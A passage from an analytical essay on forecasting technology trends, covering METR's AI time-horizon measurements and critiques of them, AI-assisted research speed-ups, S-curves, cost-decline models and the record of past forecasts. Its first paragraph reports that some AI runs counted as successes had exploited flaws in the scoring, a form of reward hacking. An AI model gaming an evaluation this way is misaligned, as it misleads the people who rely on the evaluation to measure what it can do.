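Some objections concern the measurements. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who did them, and the rest have estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, at least 16% of the runs first counted as successes on such tasks were illegitimate, usually because the system had exploited a flaw in the scoring. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,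 but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, that check used the same tasks as METR, and when METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which must have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

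Growth beyond that easy stretch avoids the problem. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of two hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 295 days later. That is 2.6 doublings, or one every 115 days. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would give a doubling time of about 210 days. Fithian's objection therefore weakens the case that progress sped up in 2024 more than it weakens the case for exponential growth.

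A deeper objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often AI completes their own staff's tasks. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

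Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from Epoch AI's index, so it is not a METR measurement. Staff may also give AI systems some tasks that nobody could complete, and four months is too short to establish a trend. But METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that systems do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. A gap this large is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work.

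METR responded with harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Slower progress where success is hard to define is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success.

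### Does AI now speed up its own progress?

Kurzweil attributed the cycle to feedback, in which better computers help engineers design the next ones. AI companies now use their models for much of their research, and METR has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the acceleration.

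This is the most direct evidence of such feedback, but outsiders cannot check it fully. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on treating equal steps on a capability index as equal amounts of progress. Even if it is right, a doubling of the pace over one year does not show whether the feedback will keep growing or settle at a higher but constant rate.

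### Why test scores trace S-curves

Nobody can score below 0% or above 100% on a test. A score that starts near zero and ends near 100 therefore has to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Suppose that a system's ability, x, measured relative to the difficulty of the test, rises by the same amount every month, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

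This is the logistic curve again, but its ceiling belongs to the test.

The Remote Labor Index shows how misleading the raw scores can be. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs, videos and data analyses. They counted how often an AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

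In the formula, x rises from −3.66 at a score of 2.5% to −0.35 at 41.3%, or about 0.25 a month over 13 months. At that constant rate, the score rises by 0.6 percentage points a month when it is at 2.5%, by 6.4 points at 50%, and by 2.3 points at 90%, which it would reach about ten months from now. Someone who looked only at the percentages would see a surge in 2026 and a plateau in late 2027, although ability had grown steadily. Real scores can also stall below 100% because some projects are ambiguous or some test answers are wrong.

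The index also gives a rough measure of the gap between tasks a computer can check and paid work. Half of the projects took professionals more than about 11.5 hours. In October 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours on METR's new tasks, so with β at 1 its chance of success on an 11.5-hour task would have been 1 / (1 + 11.5 / 3.6), or 24%. The first agent to reach even a tenth of that rate on the freelance projects was the best one, at 2.5%. Paid work was far harder for AI than its length suggested, but scores have risen since then, so progress has not been confined to tasks a computer can check.

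### The falling price of a given level of AI

Progress in AI can also be measured by how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 286-fold drop in 23 months, or a halving every 2.8 months. Improvements in chip performance per dollar, at 49% a year, would have lowered the price only about twofold. The rest of the drop came from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software and competition.

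The cost of harder tasks has also fallen. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later the company's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less.

These rates exaggerate the fall in what customers pay. Developers know the popular tests, and a small model can match an older one on a test without matching it on other tasks. Reasoning models also write many more tokens per answer, so the price of the best available performance can rise while the price of older levels of performance falls sharply. The steepest falls tend to come soon after a model first reaches a new level, because the first model to do so is rarely efficient.

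## What the cases share, and what studies of many technologies find

The cases from computing give very different answers to the four tests. The last column of the table lists the gaps between successors.

| Case | Did the old technology flatten? | Did a successor arrive in time? | Did the trend hold? | Gaps in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes | Yes, for decades | No | No, growth was far faster after 1944 | 37, 3 |
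| Vacuum tubes to transistors | No, but a limit was in sight | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Transistors per chip | Only in parts, such as the gate insulator | Yes | Mostly for counts, less so for cost | 15, 22, 5, 10 |
| Lithography | Yes, decades later than forecast | No, but extra exposures filled the gap | Yes | One change |
| Magnetic disks | Yes, around 2012 | No, about 12 years late | No | 12, 6, 8, 19 |
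| Flash memory | Yes, around 2015 | Yes | For density, but not for price since 2025 | One change |
| Clock speed | Yes, around 2005 | No | No | No successor |
| Algorithms | In some families, at proven limits | Sometimes | No common trend | Long and uneven |
| AI methods | Slowed, with no clear ceiling | Yes | Yes | 8, 4 |

The gaps are uneven in every case that has more than one, so nobody could have predicted the next date from the earlier ones. Most successors, including the vacuum tube, CMOS and heat-assisted recording, also existed for years before anyone needed them.

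The cases differ most in whether the trend survived. It held best where engineers had several separate ways to improve the same number. Chipmakers could print finer lines, make larger chips or lay them out better, and lithographers could add water and then extra exposures. Clock speed depended on falling voltage and disk density on shrinking grains, and engineers had no ready substitute for either. But all these cases come from one unusually fast-moving industry. Several groups of researchers have compared technologies from many industries, and they disagree about the usual path.

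### Long waits and sudden steps

In the textbook account, a new technology's performance follows a single S-curve, starting below the old technology's and overtaking it once. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis checked this against 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They found long periods without improvement, followed by sharp jumps. Some competing technologies overtook each other more than once, and others never did.

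In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis later reported the same repeated crossings among 36 technologies in seven markets. In computer monitors, for example, flat liquid-crystal screens first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and regained it permanently in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, and by 2006 it needed a joint venture with Samsung to make flat screens.

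Sood and colleagues then built the Step And Wait model around this pattern. For each technology the model predicts the size of the next improvement and the number of years until it arrives. It bases both predictions partly on the technology's own history and partly on the other technologies in the sample. The long-run growth rate follows from the two:

growth rate = average step / average wait

Step sizes are measured in natural logarithms, so a step of 0.35 is a 1.4-fold improvement. Magnetic storage improved by a step of that size every 1.25 years on average, a growth rate of 0.28 a year, or a doubling every two and a half years.

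To test the Step And Wait model, Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies, from light bulbs to car batteries, over 804 technology-years. They held back the last five years of each series and tried to predict them with Step And Wait and eight other models. Step And Wait's median error was about 14%, compared with 35% for an exponential curve and 36% for a logistic curve. The three models tied on a second measure, which scales each error by the level of performance.

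The simplest forecast, that nothing would change, missed by about 27%, which was better than every model except Step And Wait. Many of the technologies barely improved in five years, which favors a model that expects long waits. Step And Wait was the most accurate model for ten of the 25 technologies. For five of those ten its error was zero, which in practice means that the best product did not improve at all.

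Its results for data storage were much weaker:

| Storage technology | Typical step | Average wait | Step And Wait missed by | Exponential missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1.4× | 1.25 years | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| Optical | 3.6× | 10.8 years | 1.0× | 1.2× |
| Magneto-optical | 2.4× | 4.5 years | 5.0× | 3.7× |
| Holographic | 2.2× | 4.1 years | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| Semiconductor | 2.5× | 5.0 years | 2.4× | 2.2× |

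An exponential did better for three of the five. Magnetic storage improved in such small, frequent steps that its progress is hard to tell from a smooth curve, while optical discs went a decade at a time without improving.

Sood and colleagues conclude that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law applies even to magnetic storage, which by their figures doubled every 28 months. That rate rules out the 13-month version of Kryder's law and the 18-month version of Moore's, but it is much weaker evidence against the two-year doubling that Moore forecast in 1975.

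They also found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, possibly because the rivals compete for the same researchers and money. Kurzweil treated having many candidates as a reason to expect a prompt successor. If the finding about rivals holds in computing, having many candidates also slows progress on each one.

### Steady exponentials at very different rates

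Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016). The group studied 28 "technological domains", each a set of products that do one job using one body of knowledge. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each domain's performance over time, and in all 28 the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation (an r² above 0.7). They add that even the best fits are not perfect exponentials.

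The rates ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year, which means doubling times from about 22 years down to 13 months (Benson and Magee 2018, *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*).

Magee and colleagues also tested whether effort, measured by the number of patents, predicts progress better than time does. Patents were the worse predictor, and in nine domains they explained less than half of the variation. This can be reconciled with the finding by Bloom and colleagues that chip research had to grow 18-fold to keep density doubling on schedule, because patent counts are a crude measure of research and a trend can be steady in time while its cost keeps rising. A steady exponential trend is therefore weak evidence of how long people can afford to continue it.

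*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers an explanation for the different rates. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, and a larger stock of ideas offers more combinations, so the stock grows exponentially. How fast a field can use the new ideas depends on how many other components a change to one component disturbs, and on how strongly performance responds to a change in a design feature such as size.

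Machines that carry power do badly on the first count, because their parts must match one another and engineers must deal with side effects such as waste heat or corroding electrodes. Chips mainly move information, and designers can divide them into fairly independent parts. That advantage shrank around 2005, when heat began to make the speed of each transistor depend on how many others were on the chip.

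Measured series cover less than 15% of US patents, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* estimates improvement rates indirectly. It sorts 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains and estimates each domain's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to more than 200% for some network software. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, according to MIT News, while Moore's law corresponds to about 42%. At 25% a year, doubling takes just over three years. The fastest domains are mostly software, so computing is a poor guide to technology in general.

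### How the same history gives a staircase or a straight line

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat years without a new product. If engineers improved performance by a steady 26% a year, it would double every three years. Suppose companies launched a new product only every third year. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so their series would stay flat for two years and then double. Magee's group uses only record-breaking products, so it would have one point every three years, and the points would lie exactly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

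Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no small improvements between recorded steps, so some of the steps in their data come from that assumption. Drawing a line through record-holders instead, as in Kurzweil's chart of famous machines, hides real pauses.

A good fit to a straight line is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Take a technology that stands still for 20 years, jumps once and then stands still for another 20. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of its performance, and r² comes out at

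r² = 1 − 1/2² = 0.75

A staircase with n equal levels gives an R² of 1 − 1/n², however large the jumps, so five levels give 0.96. A technology that improved only once in 40 years, at the midpoint, would score 0.75 and pass a threshold of 0.7. Magee's group also used other statistical checks, and its series usually contain many separate records, so few of the 28 domains can be this extreme. But the fits show only that progress averaged out to a fairly steady rate over the period, not that it was smooth.

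Which description is more useful depends on the question. A company choosing parts for next year's product has to plan around individual steps. A forecast for 20 years ahead can ignore steps that come every year or two, but not those that come every ten years.

### What counts as one technology

Sood and colleagues treated a fluorescent lamp and an LED as separate technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues instead followed whole functions, such as storing information, through punched cards, tape, disks and optical discs. Both boundaries are valid, but they suit different questions. Similarly, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) wrote in the working-paper version of their study that Moore's law suits long series covering many designs, whereas a curve based on cumulative production may suit a single design in a single factory.

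The wide boundary is where faster-than-exponential growth appears. Nagy and colleagues analysed storage, transmission and computation, each with and without cost, and fitted this curve to the six series:

performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a specific date, when performance would become infinite. The best estimate of λ was negative in all six series. Because infinite performance is impossible, Nagy and colleagues concluded that such growth must break down before that date. The margins of error were too wide to determine the date.

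Faster-than-exponential growth for a whole function does not require any single technology to accelerate. Suppose an old technology improves by 10% a year, and a new one improves by 40% a year but starts out 100 times worse. The new one overtakes after

ln 100 / (ln 1.40 − ln 1.10) = 19 years

Growth in the best available performance then rises from 10% a year to 40%, although each technology improved at its own constant rate throughout. Sood and colleagues found that technologies introduced later tend to improve faster, with a correlation of more than 0.6 between growth rate and date. So Magee's constant rates within domains and Nagy's rising rates across them can both be right. On this reading, the acceleration lasts only as long as still faster technologies keep appearing. That did not happen for disk storage, where density grew by only about 4.5% a year from 2012 to 2021.

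Drawing the boundary after the fact is risky because, as Jurvetson warned, "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Nagy and colleagues quote this warning and let a computer choose the break in each series for that reason. The same objection applies to the gaps in the table above.

### The choice of measure

Sood and colleagues used one measure for each market, such as dots per square inch for printers and lumens per watt for lamps, and left out cost. A printer maker has little reason to add dots that the eye cannot see, so resolution may stay flat because customers are satisfied. Price also doesn't always follow performance. Flash memory became several times more expensive in 2026 while its density continued to rise.

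Whether progress in algorithms looks sudden or smooth can depend on how it is measured. Sherry and Thompson counted reductions in the worst-case number of steps and found rare, large improvements. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found mostly small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years, with total gains 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. These findings are compatible because a solver can become faster every year through better tuning while its worst-case bound stays the same for decades.

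### How often technologies jump off their trend

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to count sudden departures from trend in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

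AI Impacts applied this to 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a jump of more than a century that stood clearly outside the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to roughly quadruple the energy released per unit of weight, and the first atomic bombs raised it more than 2,000-fold.

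These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies chosen more or less at random and estimates that between 8 and 24% of them had a big jump.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of individual products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for all other trends. Some jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. This jump was predictable from the progress of aeroplanes, but not from the speeds of earlier Atlantic crossings.

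Something similar happened in computing in the 1940s. ENIAC was about 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which is 11 doublings. At Kurzweil's prewar pace of one doubling every three years, that was 33 years of progress in about two years. At Nordhaus's prewar pace, it was far more than a century of progress. Engineers had been improving vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, which anyone following only calculators would have missed.

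Chess programs made no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did AlexNet in image recognition, although the trend before AlexNet was only two years long. The capacity of communication cables also grew smoothly. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump often starts a period of faster progress, as happened with computers after ENIAC, rather than being a one-off gain.

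### How long the pauses last

In a cycle, progress must also resume after each pause. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 long data series, including steam power, bridges and land speed records. It lists 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. The technologies were on plateaus about 45% of the time. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times more intense in the 16 years to 1976, but it then did not improve for 19 years. The record for the longest bridge span hardly rose for about 45 years after 1937.

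AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and chose the series from earlier work, so the averages are rough. But even the 12-year pause in disk density was short by comparison. New records followed many of the plateaus, which fits the idea of repeated breakthroughs, but the plateaus lasted anywhere from five to 53 years.

One possible cause of plateaus is the mechanism behind the cycle claim, in which engineers improve a basic design as far as they can and progress restarts with a new one. AI Impacts lists several others. Cheap fuel reduces the incentive to make tractors more efficient, and several plateaus occurred during the Second World War, when research shifted elsewhere.

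Gans and colleagues go further and question whether an S-curve describes a technology. Managers use the curve to decide when to explore new ideas and when to exploit existing ones. But the usual explanation for the curve's shape is that firms explore first, which brings few visible gains, then exploit what they have learned until the gains run out. So the decisions the curve is supposed to guide also cause it. Gans and colleagues propose treating the S-curve as the outer edge of all the paths that different choices could produce. In their model, early success can also trap a start-up, because a company with a product that already sells has more to lose by replacing it.

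This agrees with what Christensen found for disk heads and Henderson for lenses, where some firms gave up on technologies that others went on improving. It applies best to start-ups and young technologies. Gans and colleagues also suggest that strategy, not physics, limits long-term performance, but this claim is too strong for mature technologies. At room temperature, a transistor needs 60 millivolts for each tenfold cut in leakage, and no strategy would have let chipmakers lower that figure.

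### Technologies that leave no record

All these studies depend on technologies that lasted long enough to produce data. Sood and colleagues started with 26 technologies but could use only 25, because ESL lighting had a single observation by 2009. Josephson-junction computers never went on sale, so they could not have appeared in a dataset of commercial products.

This affects estimates of how reliably successors arrive. Suppose that one new technology in five succeeds and then improves by 40% a year, while the other four never leave the laboratory. A survey of products would find that new technologies typically improve by 40% a year, but an investor who picked one of the five at random would have an 80% chance of getting nothing. Surveying successful technologies is a reasonable way to learn how fast they improve, but it cannot show how often a field waited for a successor that never came.

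Patent data only partly avoid the problem. The estimates for the 1,757 domains include patents on inventions that failed, but the researchers worked out the link between citations and rates of improvement from 30 technologies with measured performance. All 30 had survived long enough for someone to measure them.

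## Forecasting hardware and software capability

Historians of technology can work with complete records, but forecasters only have data up to the present. If they extend the current trend, they may be wrong because the technology is closer to its limit than its growth suggests, or because the rate of progress changes for another reason, such as a shift in funding or demand, or a new method.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

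Since a logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to P/K, the share of the ceiling already reached, its doubling time is

doubling time = initial doubling time / (1 − P/K)

A technology that starts out doubling every 24 months slows like this:

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.2 months | 100× |
| 10% | 26.7 months | 10× |
| 25% | 32 months | 4× |
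| 50% | 48 months | 2× |
| 90% | 240 months | 1.1× |

If a technology follows a logistic curve and initially doubles in capability every two years, its doubling time will have lengthened by less than three months when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Few datasets could reveal so small a change, yet the technology would reach half its ceiling in a little over six more years.

The same formula gives an estimate of the ceiling from a measured slowdown. If growth has fallen to a fraction f of its old rate, performance can still rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). In the regression on Wikipedia's table of microprocessors, growth after 2009 was 85% of its old rate, which implies that transistor counts can rise a further 6.8-fold. But even with more than 50 years of data, the confidence interval for the later doubling time is wide. Its upper end implies a further rise of only 2.8-fold, while its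 lower end implies no slowdown and therefore no visible ceiling.

### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. He calculated that people can tell the two apart once a process reaches about 13% of its ceiling, where the exponential is 15% above the S-curve. He also reasoned that a process below a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet matter much to society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by a rabbit. Computing already mattered by 2012, so he concluded that it had roughly one more factor of ten left to grow.

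He is right that no physical quantity can grow forever, but the estimate of how much growth remains depends entirely on the seedling analogy. The logistic formula does not link a technology's importance to its distance from the ceiling. The growth of a technology at 0.1% of its ceiling also looks exponential, and that technology can still improve a thousandfold.

Modis applied the argument to Moore's law, using an S-curve that he required to level off by the late 2020s at about eight times the transistor count of the time. Intel's largest processors then had about three billion transistors, so the ceiling would be around 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max exceeded that in 2023 with 92 billion, although an ordinary eight-core desktop die still has well under 25 billion.

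His other forecasts have a mixed record. A curve fitted to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the data up to 1995 followed it closely. But he also put the ceiling for American internet use at 72% of the population, and more than 90% of Americans are now online. His forecasts of world population show how much the result can depend on the choice of data. The curve fitted to 1900 to 2009 stays below ten billion people through 2100, while the curve fitted to the past 2,000 years rises toward 1.75 trillion by 2700. He gave the larger figure a margin of error of 75% either way, but even the low end of that range is more than 40 times ten billion.

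Modis also argued against Kurzweil using his own idea that a large S-curve can contain a series of smaller ones. The smaller curves last longest in the middle of the large one, so a forecaster can estimate how mature a technology is from the lifespans of successive products. Modis took Windows XP, then the longest-lived version of Microsoft's operating system, as the midpoint and estimated that Windows would be 69 to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10 lasted six years before its successor appeared, longer than XP had, so XP was not the midpoint. The method works only if the forecaster already knows that the longest lifespan is in the past.

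In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeated that his claim was about price-performance and not about any single paradigm. He agreed that price-performance has a ceiling, set by the physics of computation, but put it trillions of times above the 2012 level. A trillionfold rise is 40 doublings, or 80 years at a two-year doubling time. Both men therefore expected growth to end but disagreed about whether that was one decade away or several, and an S-curve fitted to the data available in 2012 could not have settled the question.

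### Extrapolation with error bars

Instead of guessing at a ceiling, a forecaster can extend the trend and state how far off such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to do this. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + random shock

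The drift is the average yearly change, and it is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Each shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost. The forecast is the latest cost extended at the average past rate. If σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of years of data and τ the number of years ahead, then

error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

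The first term comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. This error repeats every year, so the term grows with the square of the horizon.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report a drift of −0.50 and a σ of 0.24. Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of data and looks ten years ahead:

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/20 = 15

standard error = 0.24 × √15 = 0.93

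The central forecast is that cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Two standard errors are a factor of 6.4 in either direction, so the forecast range is 23-fold to 950-fold.

Even this range is too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula, real errors had about twice the variance it predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With their correction, the range for transistors widens to between 12-fold and 1,800-fold. The number of transistors a dollar buys doubles every 2.8 years at the low end and every 11 months at the high end.

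They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from old data and comparing the results with what happened next. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing. With the correction, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so computing is harder to forecast than most of the other industries in the sample.

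Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the model's midpoint forecast for 2024 is about $0.27. Modules sold for around $0.10 that year, which is 1.3 standard errors below the midpoint, or somewhat more after adjusting for inflation. The error is large in dollar terms but within the model's normal range. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of several methods on six energy technologies, in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

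Hard disk costs, by contrast, fell more slowly than the model would forecast. Their drift in the same dataset is −0.58 and their σ is 0.32. With 20 years of data, these values give a ten-year forecast centered on a 330-fold fall in cost, with a lower end of about 12-fold. In the years after 2012, the cost of a terabyte fell 13% a year, a rate that amounts to only a fourfold fall in a decade. The model assumes constant drift, so it cannot represent a technology that is approaching its limits.

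The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, which nobody could have known when the record began. Even so, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, as one would expect if some technologies were approaching their limits, though the data at those horizons are sparse.

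The model also helps to explain why ceilings are hard to detect. If the fall in transistor costs slowed by 10%, as it would at a tenth of the ceiling, the annual drift would change by 0.05. With yearly shocks of 0.24, a forecaster would need 92 years of data at the new rate before the change exceeded two standard errors. The 15% gap that Modis considered obvious is smaller than a typical year's shock.

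### Does progress depend on time or on production?

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making aircraft fell as manufacturers built more of them. His rule, now called Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

An experience curve models unit cost as Bx^(−w), where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w sets how quickly cost falls. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.85 for transistors, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts their cost by 45%. For solar modules, w is 0.38 and each doubling cuts the cost by 23%.

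Wright's law and the generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, seem to describe different worlds. Under Wright's law, companies that stop producing stop learning. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the calendar whatever anyone does. Yet the two predict the same thing whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, it is proportional to e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes

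cost = B × e^(−wrt)

which is Moore's law with a rate of w × r. For transistors, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.582 a year, and 0.849 × 0.582 = 0.494. The measured rate of cost decline was 0.498.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws for forecasting technology costs, using hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law. Another law, which links cost to each year's output rather than cumulative output, did worse at short horizons. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison, which shows that adding terms can improve the fit without improving the forecasts. Differences between technologies mattered about ten times as much as differences between laws.

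Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's. They also gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that future production was known, which it isn't in a real forecast. Cumulative production is a running total, so it grows smoothly and rarely departs from an exponential by enough to tell the two laws apart.

The two laws' forecasts would differ sharply if production growth changed. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production fell from 0.58 to 0.20 a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 16% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 39%. Wright's law would be the better guide if growth in production causes costs to fall. But falling costs can also increase production, since cheaper products sell more, and Lafond and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects. Magee's group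 has also found fields where costs fell exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

### How past forecasts turned out

Most announcements of the end of Moore's law have come too early. According to Modis, Moore in 1995 expected five more generations of chips, and he later put the end at around 2015. In its 2015 roadmap, the industry forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law would end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. In 2019 the finest wires on leading chips were still about 20 nanometres wide, or some 80 atoms, and the number of transistors on the largest chips kept doubling every two years for several more years. However, if the law is about the cost of a transistor, as Moore's original argument was, it may have ended around 2012, in which case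 all these dates except possibly Moore's first are too late.

By contrast, Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power were too high. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and calls the machine about 1,000 times too slow, though those figures give about 1,800. Graphics cards are a fairer test. Five of Nvidia's best consumer cards of the time cost about $6,000 and together performed about 67 trillion operations a second, about 1/300 of the speed he predicted.

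His 2001 formula gives 4.5 billion instructions a second per $1,000 in 2001 and 550 trillion in 2019, a 122,000-fold rise. The same Nvidia card offered about 16 trillion operations a second per $1,000 in 2001 money, about 3,600 times the formula's 2001 figure. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card's operations are not the same as an ordinary processor's instructions, but it implies a doubling every 18 months for 18 years, which is fast and fairly close to the historical pace. The formula overshot because it assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Steady exponential growth, which is all that the cycle claim requires, was a much better forecast than accelerating growth.

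Kurzweil rated 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports one independent assessment that found 30% of the predictions true and 57% false, and concludes that he cannot claim an accuracy above 50%. It adds that this is still better than chance, because the predictions were specific rather than yes-or-no guesses.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, but their forecasts for 2025 were reasonable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, compared with an actual score of 72.6%, and the median for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

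The errors grew in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
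| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

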